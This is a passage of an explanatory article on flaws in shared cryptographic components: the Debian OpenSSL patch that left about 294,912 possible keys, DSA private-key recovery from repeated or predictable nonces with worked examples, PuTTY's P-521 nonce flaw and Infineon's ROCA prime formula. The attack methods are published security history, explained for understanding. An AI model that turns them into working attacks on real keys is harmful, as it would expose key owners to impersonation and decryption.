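# Flaws in shared cryptographic components that weakened many keys at once

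## Keys, randomness and why many products share one generator

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets whoever holds it read certain messages or sign certain documents. Websites, bank cards, passports, software updates and cryptocurrency wallets all depend on keys. A program or chip almost always generates these keys, and most of the world relies on a few such programs and chips, so a mistake in one shared component can weaken every key it generates.

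Flaws in shared components have weakened many keys at once several times. Between 2006 and 2008 Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, generated keys from only 32,768 starting points. In 2017 researchers learned to exploit the formula that a library from the German chipmaker Infineon used to build keys. In 2026 thieves emptied cryptocurrency wallets whose secrets were far easier to guess than they looked. The keys worked normally throughout. AI models now raise a similar worry, since millions of people ask the same few models questions and could all receive the same mistake. Whether the comparison holds depends on how keys go wrong in practice.

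### Key pairs and RSA

Older ciphers use a single key, which the sender and receiver must share and keep secret. Public-key cryptography uses a matched pair of numbers instead. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, while anyone with the public key can check it, as NIST, the US standards agency, explained in a signature standard that it replaced in 2023. An attacker who learns the private key can therefore decrypt messages meant for the owner and produce signatures that computers can't distinguish from the owner's.

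RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman introduced in the late 1970s, makes the pair out of two prime numbers. Heninger (2019), in *Attacks against real-world cryptography*, a lecture by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, gives the textbook version:

1. Pick two random primes, p and q, and multiply them. The product N = p × q is the RSA modulus, which is public.
2. Pick a public exponent e. Most software always picks 65,537.
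3. Compute the private exponent d, the number for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

To encrypt a message m, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by N and keeps the remainder. The owner decrypts the result the same way, using the power d. In a small example, p = 5 and q = 11 give N = 55, and e = 3 gives d = 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. The message 7 becomes 13, the remainder when 7³ = 343 is divided by 55. Raising 13 to the 27th power and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 7, the original message.

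It is easy to factor 55 into 5 × 11 and then compute d. When the primes are large, nobody knows a fast way to recover p and q from N on an ordinary computer, and finding d is exactly as hard as factoring N. Factoring gets much harder as N grows. Lenski (2025), in *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, estimated that factoring a 512-bit modulus takes a few hours and less than $100 of rented computing. The largest general modulus known to have been factored by then had 829 bits, and most RSA keys in the survey had 2,048.

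Two people also will not pick the same prime by accident. Heninger's 2017 lecture *Random number generation done wrong* gives the number of 512-bit primes as about 10^150 and the chance of any shared prime among M keys as roughly 2M²/10^150. For ten billion keys, this is about 2 in 10^130. All of this assumes that p and q really are random.

### How a seed becomes a key

Computers follow instructions, which makes them bad at producing unpredictable numbers. Heninger (2025), in *Applied Cryptography*, describes the stages of the usual solution. A hardware random generator draws bits from physical noise, such as heat in a circuit or the jitter of an oscillator. These raw bits arrive slowly, and some values tend to appear more often than others, so a further step, often a hash function (a program that scrambles any input into a fixed-length output), evens them out to produce a seed. A pseudorandom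 generator stretches the seed into a sequence as long as needed, and the RSA software takes numbers from that sequence until it finds two primes.

The same lecture reduces key generation to four lines of code: seed the generator, draw p, draw q, multiply. Everything after the first line is deterministic, so the same seed always gives the same primes and the same key. There can therefore be no more different keys than there are different seeds, however long the keys are. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005) gives the standard example of a system that uses 128-bit keys but fills them from a generator with an 8-bit seed. An attacker who has the program can run it with all 256 seeds and get every key it can produce.

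Eastlake and colleagues estimate that a seed of a few hundred unpredictable bits, obtained at start-up or once a day, is enough for nearly any purpose. The problem is usually the source of those bits. The Netscape web browser of the 1990s took its seed from the time of day and two process numbers, the labels an operating system gives to running programs. As Goldberg and Wagner described in 1996, an attacker who knew the process numbers and the second in which a connection began had to guess only the microsecond, which had a million possible values.

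RSA needs randomness only when a key is generated. The signature schemes ECDSA (common in cryptocurrencies) and DSA also need a nonce, a fresh secret number, for every signature. If two signatures from one key use the same nonce, anyone who sees them can work out the private key. A bad random number generator on the signing machine can therefore expose a well-generated key years after it was made.

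### Entropy and the size of a search

Cryptographers measure the unpredictability of a secret in bits of entropy. A secret with n bits of entropy has about 2^n equally likely values, and those values form the search space, the set an attacker must try to be sure of success. On average the attacker succeeds halfway through. At a million guesses a second, a full search takes:

| Entropy | Possible values | Time for a full search |
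|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 72 bits | about 4.7 × 10^21 | 150 million years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years |

A million guesses a second is a round figure, and a determined attacker may manage far more. A thousandfold increase in speed offsets about ten bits of key length. It would cut the 40-bit search to 18 minutes, but the 128-bit search would still take 10^22 years.

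When the values are not equally likely, entropy is usually defined by Claude Shannon's formula, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. This average can overstate the security of a bad generator. Eastlake and colleagues imagine one that outputs zero half the time and a random 128-bit number otherwise. Shannon's formula gives it roughly 64 bits, yet an attacker who tries zero breaks half the keys. They recommend min-entropy instead, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value and gives this generator 1 bit.

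An attacker who searches seeds doesn't need to factor the public key. They run the same software the victim used, trying one seed after another, until it produces the victim's public key. This is an implementation flaw, because the software failed to carry out the mathematics as designed, and RSA itself is as strong as before. The summary of *RSA, DH and DSA in the Wild* (Heninger, 2021) describes many such cases, in which attackers exploited mistakes in code, deployment or protocols without solving the hard mathematical problem. The owner of a weak key can recover by replacing it with one from a correct generator.

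A break in the mathematics would leave no such way out, because it would weaken every key of that type, including those generated by flawless software. Lenski notes that a large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative in use today.

### Why a weak key looks like a strong one

RSA's equations work for any two different primes. A key whose primes an attacker could find in a second still encrypts, decrypts, signs and verifies like a strong one. The website still loads and the card still opens the door. The developer's tests also pass, because they check that the private key decrypts what the public key encrypts.

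Inspecting a number rarely reveals whether the generator that produced it was flawed. In *Bad Randomness*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Be'ery pointed out that randomness is a property of the process that produces a number. The number 4,719, for example, could have come from dice or from a clock. Careful systems also don't store their secret values, so an investigator who later suspects a flaw has no record to examine.

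Looking for patterns in a large sample of a generator's output catches crude failures, but Eastlake and colleagues show why passing such a test means little. If AES, the standard modern cipher, encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on under a fixed key, the output has excellent statistics, yet anyone who knows the key can predict all of it. Die rolls written as ordinary text characters do badly on the same tests but are still hard to guess. Heninger's 2025 lecture calls testing for randomness "theoretically impossible" and advises only doing as well as one can. Schneier on Security's *Lousy Random Numbers Cause Insecure Public Keys* (2012) concludes that it is easy to write a bad generator and hard to notice that it is bad.

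Comparing many keys is a more promising way to detect a faulty generator. A prime should never repeat across keys, so if a researcher gathers millions of public keys and finds repeated primes, a generator that produced them is faulty. The owner of a single key can't make this comparison with that key alone.

### Why so many products share one component

Programmers are usually told early on not to write their own cryptography. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) tested part of the reasoning behind this advice. They collected 312 vulnerabilities published from 2010 to 2020 in eight open-source cryptographic libraries, including 153 in OpenSSL, the most widely used. Only 27.2% were cryptographic errors, while 37.2% were memory errors of the kind that can affect any program written in C. In the libraries whose version histories were good enough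 to measure, the median flaw was open to attack for 4.18 years before a fix was released.

The study presents this as support for the advice against writing your own cryptographic code. It does show that even experienced developers make mistakes in such code. But every flaw in the sample comes from a shared library, so the study has no home-made code to compare with. The advice is probably still right, since an amateur would likely do worse, but following it means that one mistake by the experts can affect everyone who uses their library.

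Certification costs also encourage manufacturers to share components. Governments and banks often want products with a security certificate, and under Common Criteria, the main international scheme, most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros. A manufacturer can save much of that by building on a certified chip, because it then needs to prove only that it uses the chip correctly. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped the references among 5,394 certified products. About 62% of the smartcards reused another certified product, and more than 10% of all the products relied on a dozen components, nearly all of them chips. These chips often come with a cryptographic library, so a card maker gets the key generator with the chip. The most relied-upon component was an Infineon chip carrying the library that was found to be flawed in 2017, and 77 other products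 built on it directly or indirectly. A reference doesn't prove that a product inherits a flaw, since the product may not use the faulty function. But in a manual check of 245 references to such widely used components, 69% were cases where the other product contained the whole component.

Validation delays add to the pressure to reuse existing modules. In 2022 the CMVP, the joint US and Canadian programme that validates cryptographic modules, reported a significant backlog and encouraged the use of modules already on its list.

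The concentration is even greater in ordinary software. Libraries pick their primes in slightly different ways, which leaves faint statistical differences in the public keys. Nemec, Klinec and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Popularity of Cryptographic Libraries in Internet-Wide Scans*, used these differences to estimate which libraries had generated RSA keys. OpenSSL accounted for more than 84% of the keys on the million most popular web domains and more than 96% of the keys that programmers used to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub. Those figures are old, and newer ones count mentions of OpenSSL in product certificates. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025), in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, found the name in 1,084 of 6,446 Common Criteria certificates and 819 of 5,049 certificates under FIPS 140, the North American scheme. In recent years it has appeared in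 about a quarter of new certificates. Some of these only mention OpenSSL in passing, so the count is a rough guide to actual use.

The code within a library also usually shares one random number generator. The RSA code of Go (2024), a programming language common on servers, takes its candidate primes from a single global generator. One faulty line in that generator would affect every RSA key a program makes with that code.

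Competing brands therefore offer less variety than a buyer might think. A group at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Michigan found apparently vulnerable devices and software from 54 manufacturers. Its project page, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*, reports that the group could reproduce the fault with popular open-source components.

### Attack work that pays off more than once

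Factoring a thousand sound RSA keys takes about a thousand times the work of factoring one, since the prime factors of one key don't help with the next. Guessing the secrets behind keys can take less work when there are many targets. Suppose a billion people derive their keys from 128-bit secrets by the same public procedure. An attacker can turn each guess into a public key and compare it with all billion, so finding at least one match is about 2^30 times easier and takes about 2^98 guesses. That is still infeasible in practice, but cautious designers allow for it. The documentation for *keygen* (pkg.go.dev, 2026), a Go package for this kind of key derivation, requires at least 128 bits and advises at least 192 where an attacker might target many users at once.

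A shared flaw is far worse for defenders because once someone has found it and worked out how to exploit it, which may take an expert months, that knowledge applies to every key from the component. With the Infineon library, one method worked against all the affected keys, but an attacker still had to run the computation separately for each. If a generator has only 32,768 seeds, an attacker can run it once per seed, store the resulting key pairs, and look up each new victim's public key among them. Other people have already generated and published the Debian keys, and Lenski loaded 791,515 of them from public catalogues and checked them against keys gathered from across the internet.

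## The Debian patch that left OpenSSL with 32,768 starting points

The weak Debian keys in those catalogues exist because a volunteer tried to silence a debugging warning. Debian's maintainers take most of the software they distribute, including OpenSSL, from other projects, then adjust and package it. Other distributions, notably Ubuntu, build on the result, so one maintainer's edit can reach many machines without entering the original project's code.

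### A warning about uninitialised memory

Valgrind is a tool that watches a running program and reports suspicious uses of memory, such as reading memory before writing anything there. Such memory holds leftovers from earlier use, and reading it is usually a bug. In April 2006 Richard Kettlewell reported Valgrind warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator to Debian (*Bug#363516*, 2006).

OpenSSL read leftover memory on purpose. Its pseudorandom generator keeps an internal state, the entropy pool, and uses a hash function to mix new material into it. Programs add material by calling RAND_add and get random bytes by calling RAND_bytes. Predictable material does no harm if the pool also contains something unpredictable, so the developers added leftover memory in case it helped. In *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008), the programmer Russ Cox counted at least three places where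 the code did this. In one, OpenSSL requested random bytes from the operating system and then mixed in the whole buffer, even if the bytes it received didn't fill it. Cox thought the practice defensible in theory but mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking".

Valgrind traced its warnings to an instruction that appears twice in the same file:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The code takes j bytes from the buffer `buf` and mixes them into the pool. It appears at line 247 in RAND_add, where the buffer holds whatever data a program is adding, including random bytes from the operating system. I'll call this the seeding line. It appears again at line 467 in RAND_bytes, where the buffer is the empty space that will receive the output. OpenSSL works fine without this second line, the output line. The developers had already put it under a switch called PURIFY, named after a commercial tool similar to Valgrind,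 so that anyone bothered by the warnings could build the library without it.

Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the OpenSSL package for Debian, had to decide what to do about both lines. According to Cox, one of the original bug reports included a correct fix. Roeckx turned it down because other parts of the code also triggered the warning, which suggested the fault was in RAND_add itself.

On 1 May 2006 Roeckx raised the question on openssl-dev, an OpenSSL project mailing list. He quoted the two lines and said the best option seemed to be to comment them out, so that the compiler would ignore them. He wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). The only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less entropy, and he wasn't sure how much entropy uninitialised data had anyway.

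He got two substantive replies. Ulf Möller, writing from an openssl.org address, thought the uninitialised data had little entropy and added, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The next morning someone outside the project reported that building OpenSSL with the PURIFY switch had already removed every warning, and agreed that leaving out uninitialised memory was helpful. This person believed only one line was in question, since the other was "already commented out".

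Roeckx commented out both. Debian's bug tracker recorded the problem as fixed on 14 May 2006, in version 0.9.8b-1 of the package. The security advisory that Debian issued two years later, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), gives the first vulnerable version as 0.9.8c-1, which reached Debian's development branch on 17 September 2006. The advisory doesn't explain the four-month gap. The package then moved from the development branch into Debian's stable release and into Ubuntu.

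### Why no real entropy entered the pool

After the change, OpenSSL still opened the operating system's random source, read bytes from it and passed them to RAND_add. But *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that RAND_add now mixed in only the number of bytes it received and ignored the bytes themselves. That number depends on the program's code, so an attacker with a copy of the program knows it too. The pool always starts as all zeros.

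OpenSSL had a safeguard against an empty pool, but it did not catch the problem the patch caused. A program that calls RAND_add also passes an estimate of how much entropy the buffer contains. OpenSSL keeps a running total of these estimates, and RAND_bytes returns an error if the total is too low. Cox points out that the patched function still updated the total even though it discarded the entropy, so the check passed.

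Users gained nothing by supplying a file of their own random data through the `-rand` option in OpenSSL's command-line tools. Roeckx (2008), in *bad debian openssl and -rand option*, concluded that the option probably did change the key, but in a predictable way: "There is no way that something random can get added to the PRNG."

The patch left one input that varied from run to run, the process number, which RAND_bytes mixes in whenever a program asks for random bytes. The OpenSSL developers included it because a program on Linux can start a copy of itself that inherits the same pool, and without some difference between them, the two would produce identical "random" numbers. A separate instruction adds the process number without using `buf`, so Roeckx had no reason to change it. Debian machines numbered their processes up to 32,767 and then started again from the bottom, so the process number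 contributed at most 15 bits. An attacker could determine the rest of the seed from the software and the type of machine.

Cox suspects that the bug survived because the process number still affected the keys. If every Debian machine had generated the same key, someone would have noticed quickly, probably before the package reached a stable release. Instead, a user who made several keys got several different ones. The public warning came on 13 May 2008, after the developer Luciano Bello kept getting duplicates while generating a large number of primes for a project.

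### Who was at fault

The argument over blame started the same day. In *The perils of security tools*, Ben Laurie (2008), a member of OpenSSL's core team, blamed Debian. He argued that distributors should send their changes to the original project instead of patching their own copies, and added the rule "never fix a bug you don't understand". He wrote that if Debian had sent in this patch, the OpenSSL team would have laughed and then explained what a terrible idea it was. He also pointed out that the PURIFY switch already existed.

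The problem with this account is that Roeckx had described his plan on an OpenSSL mailing list and nobody had objected. Klimov (2008), replying on the mailing list where Laurie had posted, quoted the 2006 question and guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had bothered to check which code it was about. Laurie answered that openssl-dev was the wrong list and that Roeckx should have written to openssl-team. That defence doesn't hold up. Edge (2008) reported in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* that OpenSSL's own website described openssl-dev as the place for "Discussions on development of the OpenSSL library", and that the address Laurie preferred appeared nowhere in the project's documentation or web pages.

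OpenSSL has better arguments in its defense. Roeckx opened his message by talking about debugging applications. He didn't name the functions that contained the two lines or say that Debian would ship the result to all its users. Möller's "if it helps with debugging" could easily have referred to a temporary build on a programmer's own machine. Cox had read the exchange as approval for the version Debian shipped, but when a reader objected, he conceded that the other reading was possible. Möller's reply wasn't an official decision either. *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008), a blog post from that month, first called him a core developer and then corrected this to an ordinary team member. The other reply had pointed Roeckx to the PURIFY switch, which removes the output line but keeps the seeding line.

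Roeckx also never sent the finished patch to OpenSSL. Cox and Edge both think that sending it would probably have exposed the mistake, because developers look harder at code they are about to accept than at a question in an email. They may well be right, but Tim Hudson's account in *Bug#363516* (Hudson, 2008) gives some reason for doubt. Hudson, who used to handle vulnerability reports for RSA Security's developer toolkits, read the patch after the announcement, when he already knew it had broken the generator, and he still didn't notice on first reading that the two identical lines sat in completely different contexts. He thought attributing blame was "a pretty pointless exercise".

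Debian made the larger mistake. Roeckx shipped a change to a random number generator after writing that he didn't know what it would do, and Laurie's rule about bugs one doesn't understand applies exactly. But OpenSSL's code made the mistake easier. It contained two identical lines without explanation, one vital and one disposable, and the PURIFY switch around the disposable one made the vital one look disposable too. Debian's page on the bug attributes it to a misunderstanding about the right mailing list, "followed by misleading answers from the list". Cox called it a failure "of process, not of intelligence". Before the change began to determine the keys of Debian and Ubuntu users, its only outside review was one question and two short replies, which was remarkably little for a component that so many machines shared.

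### How the count reaches 294,912

A list of every possible key needs more than one entry for each process number, because OpenSSL mixes numbers into the pool in the form the machine stores them. Some machines use 32 bits for such a number and others 64, and some store the most significant byte first while others store it last. Yilek and colleagues allowed for three combinations, which together covered ordinary PCs, newer 64-bit machines and computers with other processors such as the PowerPC.

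The command-line tools also look for a file named `.rnd` in the user's home directory, where OpenSSL can keep random data from one session to the next. With the patch in place its contents made no difference, and any two files of 1,024 bytes led to the same key. Whether the file existed did matter, because its presence changed the sequence of calls to RAND_add. If it was missing, OpenSSL versions before and after 0.9.8f behaved differently, and Debian-based systems had shipped both. That makes three conditions: file present, file missing with the older behaviour, and file missing with the newer behaviour. The total is therefore

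32,768 process numbers × 3 machine types × 3 file conditions = 294,912 keys

for each key size. This is a little over 18 bits of entropy, where a careful design has at least 128.

Other counts from the time are lower. Debian's page gives 98,301, because it does not account for the `.rnd` file and leaves out process number 0, which belongs to the core of the operating system (32,767 × 3 = 98,301). Cox's figure of 32,767 is for a single type of machine.

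Each key size has its own set of possible keys, because the software asks for a different number of random bytes and so gets different primes. Yilek and colleagues generated the full sets for eight common sizes from 512 to 8,192 bits, about 2.4 million keys in total. Programs that call OpenSSL in different ways also produce different sets. Shortly after the announcement, several Debian users made keys with the `openssl` command on machines they knew to be vulnerable, checked the keys with Debian's new detection tool and got no warnings. The tool's list covered keys from `ssh-keygen`, which makes keys for SSH, the standard system for logging in to remote computers. The `openssl` keys were just as weak but were different numbers. Roeckx warned that a key missing from the list could still be weak.

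### One list for every victim

An attacker builds the list by giving OpenSSL a false process number of 1, generating a key, and repeating this for every other number and configuration. Yilek and colleagues wrote a modified version of OpenSSL that could imitate each condition. They put the total work at hours to days. After that, the attacker can break any victim's key by looking it up in the list. Longer keys only make the list slower to generate.

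The researchers used such a list to measure how common the weak keys were. From 17 May 2008, they made daily contact with every server on a record of those that people at the University of California, San Diego had recently visited over encrypted connections. Of the 51,838 servers that answered at some point, 751 (about 1.5%) presented a key on the list. From a match, the researchers could also tell the type of machine that had made the key and the process number. About 80% of the weak certificates came from 32-bit PCs. There was only a mild tendency toward low process numbers, although the team had expected them to dominate because they thought people generate keys soon after starting a machine.

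A web server sends its public key to every visitor, so an attacker could immediately look it up in a list of the weak keys. SSH logins were slightly harder to attack. A user stores a public key on the server and proves their identity with the private key, and an outsider usually can't see which public keys the server accepts. But an attacker could try to log in with each key on the list. H D Moore, the creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, was preparing this attack within days of the announcement. Risky Business' *Debian disaster more serious than first thought* reported that he expected it to take between 2.5 and 6 hours, and that the same list would let him decode intercepted traffic in seconds. Metasploit published its lists of keys online. Attackers may have had a head start, because Debian had put the repaired code in its public repository five days before the advisory, and anyone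 watching the repository could have worked out what was wrong.

Installing the repaired package fixed the generator but not existing keys. A private key on the attacker's list is unsafe wherever its owner uses it. Suppose someone made an SSH key on an Ubuntu laptop in 2007 and stored the public half on a company server running a different version of Linux. Anyone with the list can log in to that person's account, and because the server has never had the faulty software, its administrator has no obvious reason to suspect a problem. Edge (2008) reports in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that Debian was worried enough about its own machines to suspend SSH logins by public key and reset every password.

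The passwords were at risk because a weak key could also expose past traffic. In the simplest mode of SSL, the system then used to secure web traffic, the browser generates a secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. Someone who had recorded that traffic and later looked up the private key could read all of it. In the alternative, ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, the two sides agree on a temporary secret and the server's key only signs the exchange. An attacker who looks up that key can impersonate the server in future but can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic. Of the servers that were vulnerable on the first day, 48% used this safer mode when the team connected to them.

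Replacing a website's weak key didn't immediately stop an attacker from impersonating the site. The attacker still had the old private key and its certificate, and many browsers didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. Enright, Rescorla and colleagues (2008) trace one such certificate in their slides *(in)secure.iacr.org*. Its owner replaced it on 30 May 2008 and the certificate authority revoked it on 19 June, but a browser that skipped the check would have accepted it until January 2010. Many owners didn't replace their keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the weak servers in the survey still had weak keys, and Böck (2024), in *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, found hundreds of email-signing setups that still used them 16 years on, including some at Cisco, Oracle and GitHub.

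### How signing exposed sound DSA keys

Keys generated on patched machines were weak, but a good RSA key moved onto one was much safer, because RSA needs no further randomness once the key exists. Yilek and colleagues describe connections in the simple mode of SSL, where the browser supplies the secret, as entirely secure even if the server's generator is broken. DSA, the other signature scheme widely used on Debian, lacked this protection because every signature made on a patched machine used a nonce from the broken generator.

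A DSA private key is a number x, smaller than a public prime q. To sign a message, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the message to get a number H.
2. It picks a secret nonce k between 1 and q − 1.
3. It computes r from k by a public formula, r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q, where g and p are public numbers. The same k always gives the same r.
4. It computes s = k⁻¹(H + xr) mod q.

Here "mod q" means dividing by q and keeping the remainder, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod q. The signature is the pair (r, s).

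Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows H, r, s and q. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and x. Every possible k gives some x that fits, so a single signature with a truly secret nonce doesn't give the key away. A further signature with a new nonce adds an equation but also another unknown. If the signer uses the same nonce again, though, there are two equations and still only two unknowns:

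s₁k = H₁ + xr

s₂k = H₂ + xr

Subtracting one from the other removes x and leaves k(s₁ − s₂) = H₁ − H₂. The attacker gets

k = (H₁ − H₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod q

and then

x = (s₁k − H₁)/r mod q.

With small numbers it is easy to check. Take q = 101 and r = 20, with the nonce k = 5 and the private key x = 12. Then xr = 240, which leaves 38 when divided by 101, and k⁻¹ = 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. A message with H = 10 gets s = 81 × (10 + 38) = 3,888, which leaves 50. A message with H = 50 gets s = 81 × (50 + 38) = 7,128, which leaves 58. The attacker sees that r is 20 in both signatures, which gives away the repeated nonce, and calculates

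k = (10 − 50)/(50 − 58) = (−40)/(−8) = 5

x = (50 × 5 − 10)/20 = 240/20 = 12.

Division mod q normally means multiplying by an inverse such as k⁻¹, but these numbers divide evenly, so ordinary division gives the same answer. Real keys use much larger values of q, but a computer can still do the calculation in a fraction of a second.

On a patched machine, a nonce could repeat when two processes had the same number and had made the same calls to the generator. But an attacker who could predict k needed only one signature, because the formula gives x as soon as k is known. In the example, suppose the attacker has only the signature with H = 10 and s = 50 but knows that the nonce is between 1 and 5. Putting each guess into x = (50k − 10)/20 mod 101 gives 2, 55, 7, 60 and 12. The attacker can then compute the public key for each candidate, and only x = 12 gives the owner's published key.

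An attacker targeting a patched Debian machine would have to guess the process number and the sequence of earlier calls. For a program that starts, signs once and stops, the sequence hardly varies, so tens of thousands of guesses could be enough. A busy web server is harder to attack because it runs many processes for long periods, and every connection alters the pool in a way that depends on what the visitor's browser requested. Yilek and colleagues concluded that predicting such a server's random numbers quickly becomes infeasible unless the attacker has watched all its connections since it started. They were discussing temporary Diffie-Hellman keys, but a nonce comes from the same pool.

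Owners could not tell which of their signatures an attacker had collected, so Weimer told them in his advisory to treat every DSA key ever used for signing or logging in on an affected system as compromised. The detection tools checked keys against lists of weak ones, so they could not identify a DSA key that came from a sound generator but was later leaked by a signature. In an example on Debian's page, the tool scans a file of SSH keys and reports nothing for one such DSA key, and a note says the owner should replace it anyway. The owner had to remember every machine on which they had used the key over the previous 20 months.

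PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, had a similar signing flaw until 2024. When it signed with P-521 keys, a type of ECDSA key, the first 9 bits of every nonce were zero. According to the notice carried by Openwall (2024), an attacker needed roughly 60 signatures to recover the private key. CSA Singapore's *Cryptographic Vulnerability in PuTTY* advised users to revoke every P-521 key they had used with the program, because signatures collected before the update still reveal the key. It also warned that FileZilla, WinSCP and two other products had the same flaw because they included PuTTY's code.

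## The Infineon library that built RSA primes by formula

Debian's generator and PuTTY's nonces failed because they lacked randomness. In October 2017 a group of Czech and Slovak researchers announced a different kind of flaw, in a library that Infineon supplied for its security chips. The library had good random numbers, but it fed them into a formula that gave every prime a rigid pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could factor many of the resulting RSA keys from the public key alone.

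The flaw is usually called ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", and is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2017-15361. Nemec, Sys and colleagues describe it in full in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, which they presented at a security conference that November.

### Why smartcards construct their primes

Finding two primes by testing random numbers takes a lot of computing. A 2,048-bit RSA key needs primes of 1,024 bits, and only about one in 710 random numbers of that size is prime. Each test raises a large number to a large power, which is quick on an ordinary computer but slow on a smartcard's small processor. In 2006, Joye and Paillier's *Fast Generation of Prime Numbers on Portable Devices* called the performance of most real implementations "dramatically poor".

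Most of the failures are predictable, because half of all numbers are even, a third are multiples of 3, and so on. A program can reject these by first dividing each candidate by small primes, but Joye and Paillier explain that smartcards' arithmetic circuits are badly suited to this. Building candidates that can't have small factors is faster.

If M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a number shares no factor with M when its remainder on division by 210 is one of 48 values, such as 1, 11, 13 or 17. A program that picks one of these remainders and adds a random multiple of 210 never tests a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. This rules out 77% of all numbers, and a larger M rules out more. If M is the product of the first 126 primes, the program needs to test about 60 candidates on average instead of 710.

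Infineon constructed primes for speed, whereas other designers sometimes do so to meet standards. Some standards require that p − 1 and p + 1 each have a large prime factor, which protects against certain older factoring methods. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* describes its algorithm, "Fast Prime", as an accelerated method for cases where time is short. The algorithm's foundations date from 2000, and Infineon started using it about ten years later. The library also offered a slower method, so a product's keys were weak only if its developers had chosen the fast one.

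### The pattern in the primes

Infineon kept the algorithm secret, and the researchers could not read the program off the chip, so they worked out the algorithm from the keys. For an earlier paper, *The Million-Key Question* (2016), Švenda, Nemec and colleagues had generated more than 60 million key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard to see whether a public key reveals which product made it. A card typically took two or three weeks to produce a million pairs. In the primes from one Infineon card, some remainders on division by small primes came up far more often than others. Švenda and colleagues reported unnecessarily low entropy in several products, but judged that nobody could use it to factor keys in practice.

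They published that in August 2016. By the end of January 2017, a team including several of them had found a way to do it.

The remainders were the clue. Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, in *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, a set of slides, give some examples. An Infineon modulus divided by 11 always leaves 1 or 10, although an ordinary RSA modulus can leave anything from 1 to 10. Divided by 37, it leaves only 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possibilities. These are exactly the remainders that powers of 65,537 leave. One formula accounts for all of them:

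p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here "mod M" again means the remainder on division by M, which is the product of the first n primes, where n depends only on the length of the key. For 512-bit keys, M is the product of the first 39 primes, from 2 to 167, and for 2,048-bit keys, it is the product of the first 126, from 2 to 701. The second prime, q, has the same form as the first. The numbers k and a are secret and vary from prime to prime.

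The formula keeps p from being a multiple of any of the small primes in M, as its designers wanted. Since 65,537 is a prime larger than all of them, none of its powers shares a factor with M, so neither does p.

The primes would have had the pattern even if the chip's random number generator had supplied perfectly random values of k and a, so the attack doesn't depend on a fault in the generator.

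The pattern removes a lot of entropy because M is almost as large as the prime. Each prime in a 512-bit key has 256 bits, and M has 219, which leaves about 37 bits for k. The powers of 65,537 have about 2^62 different remainders modulo M, so the exponent a contributes about 62 bits. The total is about 99 bits of entropy, compared with about 246 for a good generator of 256-bit primes.

Even so, searching 99 bits at a million guesses a second would take about 2 × 10^16 years. In a 2,048-bit key, k has about 54 bits and a has 256, so each prime has about 310 bits of entropy, more than twice what a careful design requires. Infineon's keys were weak because an attacker who guessed part of the secret could calculate the rest, not because there were too few possible keys, as with Debian's.

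### The formula in miniature

With M = 210 the whole scheme fits on a page. Dividing 65,537 by 210 leaves 17, so the powers of 65,537 leave the same remainders as the powers of 17. Starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 17, keeping only the remainder each time, gives

1, 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173

and then 1 again. That is only 12 of the 48 remainders that a prime could leave.

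When the powers of 17 are divided by 3, the remainders repeat every 2 steps. They repeat every 4 steps on division by 5 and every 6 on division by 7. Each cycle covers every remainder except zero, so nothing looks wrong when each small prime is checked alone. But all three cycles return to their starting points together after 12 steps, the smallest number divisible by 2, 4 and 6, so the sequence reaches only 12 of the 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 combinations of nonzero remainders.

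Bernstein and Lange (2017) point out in *Reconstructing ROCA* that no other constant gives more than 12 remainders when M is 210. With a real M, dozens of cycles overlap in this way, so the powers reach only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders. For 512-bit keys, they reach about 2^62 out of 2^216.

The constant 65,537 made the design somewhat weaker, though a better constant would not have made it secure. The powers of 65,537 leave only 2 different remainders when divided by 11, while the powers of 2 leave all 10 nonzero remainders. Bernstein and Lange mention that such a choice could be a deliberate weakness with a ready excuse. They give no evidence that it was, and a programmer could have innocently chosen 65,537 because it is the usual public exponent in RSA.

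To make a small key, take k = 1 and a = 1 for the first prime, and k = 2 and a = 2 for the second:

p = 1 × 210 + 17 = 227

q = 2 × 210 + 79 = 499

Both are prime, and the modulus is N = 227 × 499 = 113,273.

### A safe design that looks almost the same

Joye and Paillier's method also builds candidates from a remainder and a multiple of M, and if a candidate isn't prime, it also multiplies the remainder by a constant and tries again. It differs in choosing the first remainder at random each time.

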